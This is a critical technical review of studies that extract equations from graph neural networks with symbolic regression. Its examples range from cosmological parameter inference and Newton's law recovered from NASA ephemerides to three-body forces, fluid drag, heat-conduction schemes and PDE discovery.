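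A neighbour's position within the linking distance has little influence on *e*₁. Moving it from right beside the halo to the edge changes *e*₁ by only 0.12, whereas a speed difference of 129 km/s can change it by more than 1. As in the overdensity formula, whether a neighbour is inside the cut-off matters most. The β term gives almost no signal for a halo in the middle of a straight filament, because neighbours on opposite sides of the halo have opposite values of β, which cancel in the sum. This counts against Shao and colleagues' suggestion that β describes the shape of structures such as filaments.

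The node formulas level off as neighbours accumulate. For a halo of average speed, *h*₁ is 1.12 with no neighbours and approaches 0.12 as the sums grow. Over the same range, *h*₁ + *h*₂ rises from −0.67 to 0.17. An extra neighbour therefore changes these values much more for an isolated halo than for one with many neighbours.

### Agreement between programs as evidence

Shao and colleagues tested the network and the formulas on halos from five other N-body programs (Abacus, CUBEP³M, Enzo, PKDGrav3 and Ramses), which simulate gravity between particles. They also used hydrodynamic simulations, which add gas, stars and black holes. The table gives average errors for tests with many values of Ω_m. It leaves out Enzo, for which they had only one simulation.

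| Halos from | Network | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Gadget | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Four other N-body programs | about 7% | about 8% |
| Two hydrodynamic programs | about 7% | about 7% |
| Gadget, with a different method of identifying halos | 8.8% | 9.2% |

If the network had relied on numerical quirks of Gadget, it should have done worse on the other programs. Some networks do fail in this way: in *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025), a convolutional network trained on Gadget had errors above 20 per cent on Ramses. In 2022, Shao and colleagues found that adding the concentration and maximum circular velocity of halos let the network extract more information but made it fail on other programs.

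That earlier result also weakens the evidence somewhat. When the researchers chose positions and speeds as inputs in 2023, they already knew that these carried over between programs. The network carries over about as well as the formulas do, so the agreement supports the choice of inputs more than the form of the equations. A quite different set of formulas that matched the network equally well would probably pass the same tests.

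Comparing messages with a force is a stricter test, because a network can predict well and still fail it. A partial substitute would be to train several small networks from different random starting weights and check whether their formulas agree, apart from linear mixing of the components. The 2023 paper gives formulas for only one network.

### Galaxies and the retuned constant

Astronomers observe galaxies, not halos, and a large halo may contain several galaxies while a small one contains none. The network failed on simulated galaxies. The formulas also failed until the researchers retuned *s*, the constant that rescales the speeds, for each set of simulations.

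| Simulations | *s* (km/s) | Error, all catalogues | Error, 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 126.5 | 15.35% | 9.76% |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.85% | 10.34% |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.89% | 7.02% |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.17% | 12.24% |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.50% | 8.29% |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.08% | 4.08% |

The last column leaves out catalogues whose galaxy counts fall outside the range of halo counts in the training catalogues. SB28 varies 28 physical parameters at once, including several that were fixed in training, so an error of 12 per cent there is impressive. The low error for SWIFT-EAGLE is much less impressive, because all of those simulations have an Ω_m of 0.3 and the researchers tuned *s* to reproduce it.

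Shao and colleagues conclude that the formulas extrapolate better than the network. The comparison is uneven because they retuned *s* for the formulas but not for the network, even though the network's inputs use the same rescaling. Retuning *s* for both would show whether the advantage comes from the formulas or from the retuning.

Tuning *s* also requires simulations whose Ω_m is already known, whereas for the real universe Ω_m is the quantity to be inferred. The best values of *s* range from 100 to 147 km/s. The researchers suggest that *s* reflects how many galaxies a simulation produces, especially small ones orbiting larger ones, and leave how to set it to future work.

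### What could the speeds reveal about matter?

Shao and colleagues call their physical interpretations speculative and offer them only for the message formulas. They suggest that a large difference in speed between neighbours indicates strong gravity, so the network may be using speeds as a stand-in for mass. They also point to older methods that estimate Ω_m from the relative velocities of galaxy pairs. In the abstract, they speculate that the equations may reflect a fundamental relation between Ω_m and the positions and velocities of halos or galaxies.

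Speeds depend on Ω_m because it sets how strongly a given overdensity attracts its surroundings, as Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026) explain in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*. On large scales, velocities are roughly proportional to Ω_m^0.55, so they grow by a factor of 2.4 as Ω_m goes from 0.1 to 0.5. This relation breaks down at distances as short as 1.35 Mpc/h, though gravity still depends on Ω_m there.

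The link to relative velocities is weaker. The formulas contain the difference between two halos' speeds, which is not the speed of one halo relative to the other. If two halos are each moving at 200 km/s, the difference is zero whether they travel side by side or approach head-on, but their relative speed is zero in the first case and 400 km/s in the second.

Neighbouring galaxies may also matter less than the formulas suggest. Baldwin and colleagues trained networks on Astrid using only galaxy velocities along one direction, without positions or links. These networks estimated Ω_m with an error of about 18 per cent on Astrid and 25 per cent on other simulations, while always guessing the average Ω_m gave errors of 42 to 48 per cent. Graph networks with positions and links had errors of about 10 per cent on Astrid and 10 to 17 per cent elsewhere.

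Much of the information therefore seems to lie in the overall distribution of velocities. An earlier study failed to extract Ω_m from velocities alone, and Baldwin and colleagues call the contrast provisional because it depends on how the networks' layers are built. They did not test the 2023 equations, and a direct test by anyone else is hard to find. Shuffling the speeds among the halos of each catalogue would be a simple check. If the estimates barely changed, the formulas would be using the distribution of speeds rather than the relation between neighbours.

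Other recent work extends the approach but does not test these equations. *Galaxy Phase-Space and Field-Level Cosmology* (2025) reports a graph network that works across hydrodynamic simulations and simpler models of galaxy formation once some catalogues are removed. *Cosmology with one galaxy* (2026) gives a formula relating Ω_m to the properties of individual galaxies.

### Outside the simulated cube

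Despite the word "universal" in the paper's title, the formulas' estimate of Ω_m depends on the size of the volume. The final formula uses totals over all halos, so twice as many halos with the same kinds of surroundings give twice the totals. If the formulas correctly give an Ω_m of 0.3 for one cube, they would give 0.54 for two such cubes treated as a single catalogue, although the matter density is the same. Anyone applying them to a larger region would have to cut it into cubes of the original size.

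Another problem is that a cube cut from a larger region lacks some of the links between halos that the training simulations include. Those simulations have periodic boundaries, so a halo near one face has neighbours across the opposite face. About 29 per cent of the cube's volume lies within 1.35 Mpc/h of a face, so many halos can lose neighbours.

Shao and colleagues tested this on 100 cubes from a large IllustrisTNG simulation. All the estimates of Ω_m were off by a similar amount, and after they added a constant to correct this, the average error was 11.1 per cent. The same constant worked on 27 smaller simulations with their periodic boundaries removed, where the error was 2.2 per cent. But Ω_m was about 0.3 in every case, so these tests don't show whether the corrected formulas can distinguish one value of Ω_m from another.

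Like the overdensity formula without mass, these formulas need all three components of each galaxy's velocity, not just the one along the line of sight. Even the line-of-sight component is uncertain, because separating a galaxy's own motion from the expansion of the universe requires an independent measurement of the galaxy's distance. Baldwin and colleagues used exact simulated velocities, so their errors of 10 to 25 per cent don't include this uncertainty either.

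## Does the method work on real observations of the solar system?

All the networks described so far learned from simulations. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression on its message function gave Newton's law of gravitation. They did not give the network the bodies' masses, so it had to learn those too. However, they built Newton's second and third laws into the network, and their data came from a gravitational model that other scientists had fitted to observations.

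### The data

The data cover the Sun, the planets, and the moons with a mass above 10¹⁸ kg (less than a 70,000th of our Moon's), 31 bodies in all. The researchers took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from January 1980 to January 2013 from NASA's online HORIZONS service. They calculated accelerations from the changes in velocity. They used the first 30 years, about 526,000 snapshots, for training and the last three for validation.

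In some ways these data are harder to learn from than the simulated ones. The earlier networks were trained on thousands of systems with random masses and starting positions, but these data cover only one system, whose bodies stay close to their usual orbits. They span thirty years, which is about one orbit of Saturn and less than a fifth of an orbit of Neptune. They also leave out asteroids and small moons, which exert a pull too.

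The data are easier in another way, because they come from calculated orbits. No telescope records Neptune's three-dimensional position every 30 minutes. Tables of such positions are called ephemerides, and NASA JPL's *Description of Orbits and Ephemerides* explains how JPL's scientists make them. They calculate orbits from relativistic equations of motion, compare the results with measurements such as radar echoes and angles between planets and stars, correct the force model, and repeat. *The JPL Planetary and Lunar Ephemerides DE440 and DE441* (Park, Folkner and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes "fitting numerically integrated orbits" to observations.

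The network therefore learned from the output of a gravitational model. The model agrees very closely with measurements, so the tables are a good record of how the planets move. But the difficult step of converting angles in the sky to positions in space had already been done, with the help of the law that the network was supposed to reveal. Lemos and colleagues describe the data as noisy, but calculated orbits are much smoother than raw measurements, so it is easier to get accelerations from them.

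### The imposed structure

The network computes the acceleration of body *i* as

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = \frac{1}{\mu_i}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{e}_{ij}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_{ij} = -\mathbf{e}_{ji}.$$

Here **e**_ij is the message that body *i* receives from body *j*, and μ_i is a single number that the network learns for body *i*. The message function is a small neural network whose inputs are μ_i, μ_j and the displacement between the two bodies. The table lists what the researchers imposed.

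| Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|
| Messages have three components | Messages are as long as forces in space |
| The two messages between a pair are equal and opposite | Newton's third law always holds |
| The summed messages are divided by μ_i | Newton's second law replaces the node function |
| Only relative positions are inputs | Moving the whole system changes nothing |
| Training examples are rotated at random | The network learns to treat all directions alike |
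| Distances, masses and force strengths are on logarithmic scales | The network can handle a very wide range of values |

The rotations matter because the planets orbit in nearly the same plane, and the outer ones never complete an orbit in the training data. Without rotations, the network could learn a different rule for each direction.

The message is a force by construction, because the only step after summing the messages is a division by μ_i. In the 2019 and 2020 networks, the node function could undo a rotation or rescaling of the messages.

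The logarithmic scales also help with the law itself. Newton's law for the strength of the force becomes

$$\log F = \log G + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 2\log r,$$

where *G* is the gravitational constant. This is a linear function of the logarithms, about the easiest kind for a neural network to learn. The scales don't favour an exponent of 2 over 1 or 3, but they do favour powers of *r* over other laws, such as the spring force.

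### How can a network learn masses?

Newton's third law lets the network determine masses from mutual accelerations. The Sun accelerates Jupiter about 1,047 times as strongly as Jupiter accelerates the Sun. The two messages have the same size, so the accelerations can differ only because the network divides the messages by different numbers. The number for Jupiter must be 1/1,047 of the number for the Sun, which is the ratio of their masses. The physicist Ernst Mach proposed defining mass this way in the nineteenth century.

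Accelerations determine only the ratios of the masses, because multiplying every μ and every message by ten would leave the predictions unchanged. Lemos and colleagues therefore fixed the Sun's μ at 1.

Without the third law, the learned numbers wouldn't have to be masses. The message to Jupiter could contain any factor that depends on Jupiter's number, as long as dividing the message by that number gave the right acceleration. The numbers would then be little more than labels for the bodies.

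### Training and restarts

The accelerations differ greatly, so an ordinary error measure would mostly reflect the bodies that accelerate fastest. Lemos and colleagues divided each squared error by the square of the true acceleration, which gives a distant planet as much weight as a fast inner moon. They also added noise to the inputs to make the network more robust to the errors it accumulates along an orbit.

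Training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, so the researchers started again whenever it ended with a validation loss above 0.5. The best runs typically had a loss close to 0.05. The researchers kept ten successful runs with different random starting weights. This selection is fair in that it uses only the accelerations, so someone who didn't know the masses or the force law could apply the same rule. The paper does not report how many runs failed.

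The network's error in the accelerations was about 0.2 per cent on the validation data. This figure is an average of squared relative errors, so the typical error is larger, at about 4.5 per cent (the square root of 0.002).

Such errors matter when the network predicts an orbit by applying its accelerations step after step. If it made the Sun's pull on the Earth 1 per cent too weak, the Earth's predicted year would be about a week too long. The predicted orbits followed the true ones at first but began to deviate after several months.

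### From the network to Newton's formula

For symbolic regression, the researchers used 500 examples that the network had not seen in training. The inputs were the learned masses, the displacement and the distance *r*, and PySR could combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested more than a hundred million formulas. For the *x*-component of the force, the highest score went to

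$$F_x = -\frac{G\,M_1M_2\,x}{r^3},$$

which is Newton's law, with a constant close to the true one. The other two components gave similar results.

Imposing Newton's second law made this search easier than the earlier ones, where a message component was usually a mixture of Δ*x* and Δ*y*. Here the first message component has to be the force along *x*, so the correct formula needs only one coordinate. Its complexity is 13, compared with 17 for a mixture of two coordinates, each with its own constant.

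Orbits calculated with this formula and the network's masses were more accurate than the network's own. The short formula for dark-matter halos had also done better than the network it came from. The researchers then replaced the message function with the formula and refitted the masses and the constant. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent, and the orbits became as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

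The mass errors may be larger than they sound, because the percentages may describe the logarithms of the masses. The network stores logarithms and the paper's plots show them, but the text does not specify which quantity the percentages refer to. For a moon of 10⁻¹¹ solar masses, a 9.1 per cent error in the logarithm would make the mass wrong by a factor of about 10, and a 1.6 per cent error would make it wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The improvement is large whether the percentages refer to the masses or their logarithms.

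### Masses that the orbits barely reveal

A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration under gravity, so its orbit gives almost no information about its mass. The mass can only be found from the accelerations of other bodies.

Jupiter's mass is easy to determine because it controls the orbits of Jupiter's moons. Mercury and Venus have no moons, and Mars's moons were too small to include. Mercury's clearest effect in the data is probably on the Sun, which it accelerates about 3 per cent as strongly as Jupiter does. That is less than the network's typical error. The masses of small outer moons are much harder to determine. Phoebe, for example, pulls on Saturn less than a millionth as strongly as Titan, Saturn's largest moon, so almost any mass for Phoebe would fit the accelerations equally well.

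Lemos and colleagues tested this explanation by scoring each body's gravitational influence. They divided its mass by its distance from each other body, added up the results and averaged them over time. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between this score and the error in the mass was −0.64 for the network, which means it generally estimated the masses of influential bodies more accurately. After the refit, the correlation was −0.87. It probably strengthened because the formula removed the network's own errors, which had affected the masses of influential bodies too, and left errors that depended mainly on how much each body pulls on the others.

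The spread over the ten runs shows the different solutions at which training happened to stop. The researchers warn that it isn't a true margin of error for the masses, since all ten runs could share the same bias. A true margin of error would require the probability of each possible mass given the data, which their method does not calculate.

### How much of the answer did the researchers supply?

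The assumptions built into the network, including two of Newton's laws, determine much of the force law in advance, but they don't guarantee that the method will recover Newton's law of gravitation. If no direction in space is special, a force that depends only on two masses and a displacement must point along the line between the bodies. Only its strength as a function of the two masses and the distance remains unknown.

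The rest had to come from the data. Bodies at the same distance from the Sun accelerate equally whatever their masses, so the force on a body must be proportional to its mass. By the third law, the force must then be proportional to the other body's mass too. Newton used the third law in much the same way in the *Principia*. The inverse-square dependence on distance and the values of the masses also come from the data.

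Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", and that spherical coordinates and logarithms made learning easier. They respond that every discovery requires assumptions. For example, nobody can write an equation of motion without concepts of space and time, or state a force law such as Hooke's law for springs without a theory of mechanics. They present the method as a tool for scientists, and its formulas as candidates for further experiments.

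This reply is partly convincing. People can test Newton's second and third laws with colliding balls, without knowing anything about gravity, so assuming them is not circular. But the researchers chose their assumptions knowing which law they hoped to find. They did not report what happens when each assumption is removed, so it is unclear which ones the result depends on.

The third law would be the wrong assumption in some systems, because a network with equal and opposite messages could not represent their forces. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) filmed charged dust particles in a plasma, a gas of ions and electrons. Their networks also used the second law but allowed the two forces between a pair to differ. For two nearly identical particles at different heights, one force was about twice the other at the shortest distance. Ions streaming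 past each particle form a wake below it, which affects the lower particle differently from the upper one.

Zhong, Miller and Maggioni (2021) assumed less about the solar system in *Machine Learning for Discovering Effective Interaction Kernels between Celestial Bodies from Ephemerides*. They used 500 years of daily NASA data for ten bodies and assumed that each body accelerates another along the line between them by an amount that depends only on distance. They did not specify the role of mass or assume that the force is a power of the distance. The learned curves for the Sun's pull on the planets differed from Newton's law by only about one part in 100,000. However, the method needs a separate curve for each ordered pair of bodies, or 90 curves for ten bodies, while Newton's law is a single formula.

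The same study shows that the ephemerides contain effects that Newton's law does not explain. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 577 arcseconds per century in the NASA data and by 533 in a Newtonian simulation. Einstein's theory explains most of the difference. The curves of Zhong and colleagues gave a shift of 567. The network that Lemos and colleagues trained had errors far too large to detect such a small effect, and a preference for short formulas would make symbolic regression less likely to include it.

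A network without Newton's laws built in can predict orbits well and still give no sensible force law. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the strength of the force on a planet, and ran PySR on those outputs for five samples of solar systems. PySR returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. PySR did recover Newton's law in all five samples when it was run on the outputs of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself was not at fault. The transformer had a harder task, because it had only the positions and had to infer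 the masses. The comparison with Lemos and colleagues is also indirect, because they fitted a formula to an internal message rather than to outputs after further training.

A weaker assumption than Newton's laws may be enough for a transformer to represent forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on single planets orbiting a fixed sun, with continuous coordinates and some noise in the inputs. They then looked for quantities that a linear formula could read from the network's internal values. With only the last two positions as input, the force was readable with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but the size and shape of the elliptical orbit were readable with an R² of 0.998, and the transformer predicted orbits more accurately. Limiting the input to two positions is still an assumption borrowed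 from mechanics, in which a body's position and velocity determine what happens next. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network had no masses to learn. The researchers also had to know the force in order to look for it, and they did not extract an equation.

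## What happens when the interaction is not a force between pairs of particles?

Gravity, springs and electric charges suit a graph network because the force on a body is the sum of separate contributions from the other bodies. Many interactions don't have this form. The force between two atoms can depend on where a third atom is, and a sphere in a fluid changes the flow around all its neighbours.

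A network with one round of messages has a definite limit here. If the node function is linear in the summed message, as in the argument for linear messages, the prediction has the form

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}_i = A(\mathbf{v}_i)\sum_j \phi^e(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j) + \mathbf{c}(\mathbf{v}_i).$$

Adding a sender then changes the prediction by the same amount, whichever other senders are present. Suppose **c** is zero, one sender alone accelerates the receiver by 3, and another alone accelerates it by 2. A model that fits both cases must predict 5 when both senders are present. If the true acceleration is 4, no message function can reproduce all three cases.

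A nonlinear node function could turn a sum of 5 into 4 and leave sums of 3 and 2 unchanged. If long messages encoded the senders' positions, the node function could calculate any force from them, but a formula for the message would then describe only the encoding.

### Three atoms at once

The Axilrod–Teller energy, which physicists derived in 1943, is a small correction to the forces between neutral atoms. It depends on the triangle that three atoms form:

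$$V = \nu\,\frac{1 + 3\cos A\cos B\cos C}{a^3\,b^3\,c^3}.$$

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of the triangle, *A*, *B* and *C* are its angles, and ν sets the strength. In an equilateral triangle each cosine is ½, so the numerator is 11/8 and the atoms push each other apart. When the atoms lie in a line, the numerator is −2 and they pull together. Doubling every distance divides the energy by 2⁹, or 512.

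No sum of pair energies can equal the Axilrod–Teller energy. Suppose one did. When atom 3 is very far away, the Axilrod–Teller energy is practically zero whatever the distance between atoms 1 and 2, so the pair energy of atoms 1 and 2 can't depend on that distance. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so the sum would be a constant. But the true energy changes with the size and shape of the triangle.

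Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, recovered this law from motion. They used a Lagrangian network, which derives the motion from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy and, unlike a graph network, has no messages. They fixed the kinetic energy at its known form and trained an ordinary neural network to compute the potential energy from the three distances and the cosines of the three angles. The training data were 120,000 arrangements of three identical particles in a plane, with the particles' accelerations.

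The force changes so steeply with distance that the choice of particle arrangements in the training data strongly affected accuracy. Two networks differed only in how often their training data included compact triangles. For an equilateral triangle with sides of 1, the network trained on many of them had an error of 0.8 per cent, and the other had an error of 125 per cent.

PySR, run on the learned potential, returned

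$$V = 0.9 + 1.0\,\frac{1.0 + 3.0\cos A\cos B\cos C}{a^3\,b^3\,c^3} + 0.007\,(b + c).$$

The middle term is the correct law. The constant doesn't affect the motion, and the last term comes from a slight error in the network, which doesn't treat the three particles quite alike.

When the researchers gave PySR only the distances, the best formula reached an R² of about 0.4 and had no angular term. The distances determine the angles through the law of cosines, but the search would have to construct the angles itself. The product of the three cosines has a complexity of 5 if the cosines are inputs, but 49 if it is written in terms of distances, with squares as products. As in the searches for pair forces, success depended on someone choosing suitable variables. However, the same network learned no false dependence on angle when trained on particles with only pair forces, so the choice of variables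 did not force an angular law on the data.

### When the pair force hides the rest

Real atoms also attract and repel each other in pairs, and these pair forces are much stronger. Kalabalık and colleagues added the Lennard-Jones pair energy to their simulation and compared a network trained on the pair forces alone with one trained on the full forces. The table gives median accelerations and errors, in the simulation's units.

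| Strength of the three-body term | Size of its contribution | Error, pair-only network | Error, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in argon | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.091 |
| Ten times stronger | 0.087 | 0.162 | 0.065 |

Even on pure pair forces, the pair-only network had an error of 0.045, five times the three-body contribution in argon. The full network therefore couldn't pick out the three-body term at its strength in argon. When the researchers supplied the exact pair energy, so the network had to learn only the three-body term, the error fell to 0.00011. When the three-body term was ten times as strong, the full network learned both terms together.

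The size of the pair error may not be the whole explanation, because the full network did worse in argon than at ten times the strength, even though the argon forces are closer to pure pair forces. Chance differences in training may also have contributed. The published formulas come from networks trained on the three-body term alone, so they don't show whether PySR could separate the two terms in a combined potential.

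Measured data would add another difficulty, because small errors in position can cause large errors in the calculated accelerations. The researchers also trained on simulated trajectories and calculated the accelerations from recorded positions. PySR again found the law, with a strength of 1.016 instead of 1. But for triangles with initial sides between 0.8 and 2.5, position errors of 0.00001 made the calculated accelerations wrong by 27 per cent, and PySR then found the law in only one of two runs.

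### Spheres in a fluid

A sum over pairs only approximates the forces on spheres in a slow, viscous flow, because each sphere alters the flow that reaches the others. In *Graph Networks as Inductive Bias for Genetic Programming*, Reuter, Elmestikawy and colleagues simulated flow past 30 fixed spheres in a cube. They used graph networks to predict how far the force on the central sphere, along the direction of flow, differed from the average. They simulated 500 random arrangements at each of four densities and rotated them to get 3,000 examples per density.

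The table compares two designs by mean squared error, in units of 0.0001. One predicts the force as a plain sum of messages, and the other passes that sum through a node function. For the plain sum, the table gives the error of the better of two published formulas.

| Share of volume filled by spheres | Plain sum, network | Plain sum, formula | Node function, network | Node function, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
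| 6.4% | 1.20 | 1.88 | 1.06 | 1.57 |
| 12.5% | 1.73 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 2.09 |
| 21.6% | 2.06 | 2.47 | 1.67 | 2.48 |
| 34.3% | 1.91 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 2.19 |

The node function improved the network at three of the four densities. But each of the four formulas that PySR found for it is a multiple of the sum plus a constant, with the average fluid velocity added in one case. The complete formulas are therefore still sums over pairs. If the node function had learned how neighbours modify each other's effects, the formulas do not include it.

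For the plain sum at 12.5 per cent, the formula is

$$\sum_j \left[0.00839 + \frac{0.01578\sin\theta_j - 0.01644}{r_j}\right],$$

where *r* is the distance to a neighbour and θ is presumably its angle from the direction of flow. A neighbour directly upstream or downstream contributes −0.016/*r* besides the constant, and one at the side only −0.0007/*r*. This makes sense if spheres in line with the flow shelter each other. The constant adds 0.24 for the 29 neighbours, however they are arranged, so the formula wouldn't carry over to a different number of neighbours.

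In some of the other formulas, PySR used −log *r* or e^(−*r*) instead of 1/*r*. These functions look similar over the short distances inside the cube, so the formulas are better read as convenient approximations than as a law of how the effect weakens with distance.

### Heat flow between cells

Heat conduction involves no particles, but its standard simulation is a sum over pairs. The finite-volume method divides a surface into small cells, and in each time step every cell exchanges heat with the cells next to it:

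$$T_P^{\text{new}} = T_P + \Delta t\,S_P + \frac{\Delta t}{V_P}\sum_N \alpha\,\frac{A_{PN}}{\delta_{PN}}\,(T_N - T_P).$$

*T_P* is the temperature of cell *P*, *V_P* its area and *S_P* any heat source in it. *A_PN* is the length of the edge it shares with cell *N*, δ_PN is the distance between their centres, and α measures how quickly heat spreads.

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, trained a graph network on examples with only two cells. For the message function, PySR then gave *c*(*A*/δ)(*T_N* − *T_P*), where *c* is a constant corresponding to α. For the node function, it gave the rest of the rule. Together, the two formulas are exactly the finite-volume method.

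Part of this result is puzzling because the paper describes the training cells as identical triangles, so *A*, δ and *V* had the same values in every example. Such data can show that the heat flow is proportional to the temperature difference, but not that it is proportional to *A*/δ, since *A* alone with a different constant would fit equally well. The researchers' later experiments avoid this problem by using 100 larger meshes, some with cells of very different sizes.

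A network trained on two cells also worked on meshes of about 300 cells, but only with an L1 penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, it fitted the training data just as well but failed on the meshes. This task was easier than finding the formula, because the network received the heat flow between each pair of cells as an input and only had to combine the inputs correctly.

### An equation or one of its solutions?

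Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data*, tried to find differential equations from measurements taken at 100 times on a coarse 32 by 32 grid, with up to 10 per cent noise. Each grid point is a node, and messages have one or two components. The formulas could also use coordinates, time and estimates of how steeply the field changes.

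For a vibrating surface with 0.2 per cent noise, PySR returned

$$u = \sin(3.1416x)\,\sin(3.1416y)\,\cos(3.1416t),$$

with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰. This is the exact wave that generated the data, but it isn't the wave equation. It contains no message and would be useless for a wave that started with another shape. With 10 per cent noise, the error rose to 0.078, more than half of the roughly 0.125 that comes from always predicting zero.

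The fluid example has a similar weakness. In the data, a pattern of vortices keeps its shape as it fades, losing about 1 per cent of its speed per time step. With 0.1 per cent noise, the node formula multiplied the horizontal velocity by 0.9900558 at each step, against a true value of 0.9900498, and made only a tiny correction from the messages. That multiplier is very accurate, but most flows don't fade uniformly. Without noise, the node formula ignored the messages.

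The closest approach to an equation came from a patch of material that drifts and slowly spreads. The true equation has drift terms −0.18*u_x* − 0.09*u_y*, where *u_x* and *u_y* are the slopes of the field in the two directions. With 0.5 per cent noise, PySR found

$$u_{\text{new}} = u - 0.004\,(u_x + 0.51\,u_y - u).$$

The ratio of the two slopes is almost right, but the last term makes the material grow by 0.4 per cent per step, and the spreading is missing. Chen and colleagues count both solutions and equations as successes, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe one data set. To make the method find an equation, they could train on many starting shapes at once, so that no single solution would fit them all.

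### Searching for the structure as well

In these studies, the researchers decided beforehand how the network would combine its messages. Shi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Symbolic Models for Graph-Structured Physical Mechanism*, included this choice in the search. They start with a full graph network, which can also compute properties of the whole system. Their program chooses the number of rounds of message passing, then tries deleting each function and each input, and finally shortens the messages. It keeps a change if the saving in complexity outweighs any increase in error. Symbolic regression then replaces the remaining parts with formulas.

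One example is the power used by an electrical circuit, which is the sum of (*V_i* − *V_j*)²/*R_ij* over all resistors, where *V_i* and *V_j* are the voltages at a resistor's ends and *R_ij* is its resistance. The program tried one to three rounds and selected one round. It then removed the node function, which the calculation doesn't need, and reduced the message to a single number. Someone still had to choose how much weight to give complexity, but not the message length.

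The table shows the R² between the outputs of the extracted formulas and the true outputs. The fixed design is the one Cranmer and colleagues used for forces.

| Problem | Fixed design | Full graph network | Searched design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Springs with outside forces, relative to the centre of mass | 0.203 | 0.529 | 0.917 |
| Power of a circuit | – | 0.587 | 1.000 |
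| Entropy production in heat conduction | – | 0.318 | 1.000 |
| The same with external heat | – | 0.189 | 0.993 |

In the second problem, an outside force on any body moves the centre of mass, so it changes the relative acceleration of every other body, including those not connected to it by a spring. A sum over neighbours can't include this effect. The paper describes the formula found by the search as identical to the true one, but its R² is 0.917, so at least the constants must differ.

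Shi and colleagues also applied the method to recorded movements of people in corridors, where no exact law exists. For people walking in one direction, the discovered formula combined a sum over neighbours with the average speed of the crowd. It had an R² of 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the social force model, a standard formula from 1995. For people walking in both directions, the values were 0.81 and 0.68. In both discovered formulas, people tend to dodge to the right, and someone ahead who is walking faster has no repulsive effect.

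This approach still depends on a trained network whose parts have readable formulas. A program called ND² avoids that by letting the formula search itself use sums over neighbours, as Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026) explain in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*. A neural network guides the search but doesn't have to contain the law.

### Several rounds of messages

In large learned simulators with several rounds of messages, each round carries information one link further, so after *k* rounds a node can respond to others up to *k* links away, as *Data-Efficient Time-Dependent PDE Surrogates* (2025) describes. With two rounds, a network is no longer limited to sums over pairs, because the second message from body 2 to body 1 can depend on the position of body 3.

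But extra rounds also make the messages harder to interpret. Messages within a round still have to add up, which favours linear transformations, but this constraint doesn't apply to the numbers a node keeps from one round to the next. For example, the first round could store a temperature as its cube and the second could take the cube root, without changing the predictions. A researcher who fitted a formula to the stored number would then find the cube of the temperature instead of the temperature itself.

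In one small case, two rounds did give readable formulas. Garnier and colleagues trained a two-round network for heat conduction, using a loss based on the heat equation instead of examples of correct temperatures. They then fitted formulas to the message and node functions of both rounds. Together, the formulas carry out the midpoint method, a standard way to improve accuracy. The first round estimates the temperatures half a time step ahead, and the second uses those estimates to calculate the heat flow for the whole step.

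Suppose two cells have temperatures of 1 and 0, and each cell's temperature moves toward the other's at a rate of 0.2 times the difference per step. A single round takes the first cell to 0.8. The midpoint method first estimates temperatures of 0.9 and 0.1 halfway through the step, then uses their difference of 0.8 to get 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. The exact answer is about 0.835.

The printed formula doesn't exactly match the midpoint method when cells have heat sources of different strengths, because it adds a full step's worth of source heat to the half-step estimate instead of half a step's worth. Garnier and colleagues call it "much more tedious" to reconstruct how information moves through two rounds. Their other design avoids this by using one round with a separate message function for cells two links away.

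Yao and colleagues fitted formulas to deeper networks, with up to six layers of computation, that predicted properties of molecules and materials rather than motion. One task was to predict how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces. Their most accurate set of formulas contained 1,912 coefficients and linear terms, and a sparser version had 801. Reducing the sparser version to a formula with two main terms raised the error from 0.21 to 0.66 electronvolts, hardly better than the 0.69 from symbolic regression on simple averages. With 30 terms, the error was about 0.47. The researchers also say their designs can't express relationships that explicitly require angles between several atoms, such as the Axilrod–Teller energy.

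Studies that fit equations to every round of a large particle simulator are hard to find. The number of formulas alone would be a problem. With ten rounds, and 128 numbers in each message and each node, replacing the message and node functions would take 2,560 formulas. Errors in the early rounds would also change the inputs to all the later ones.
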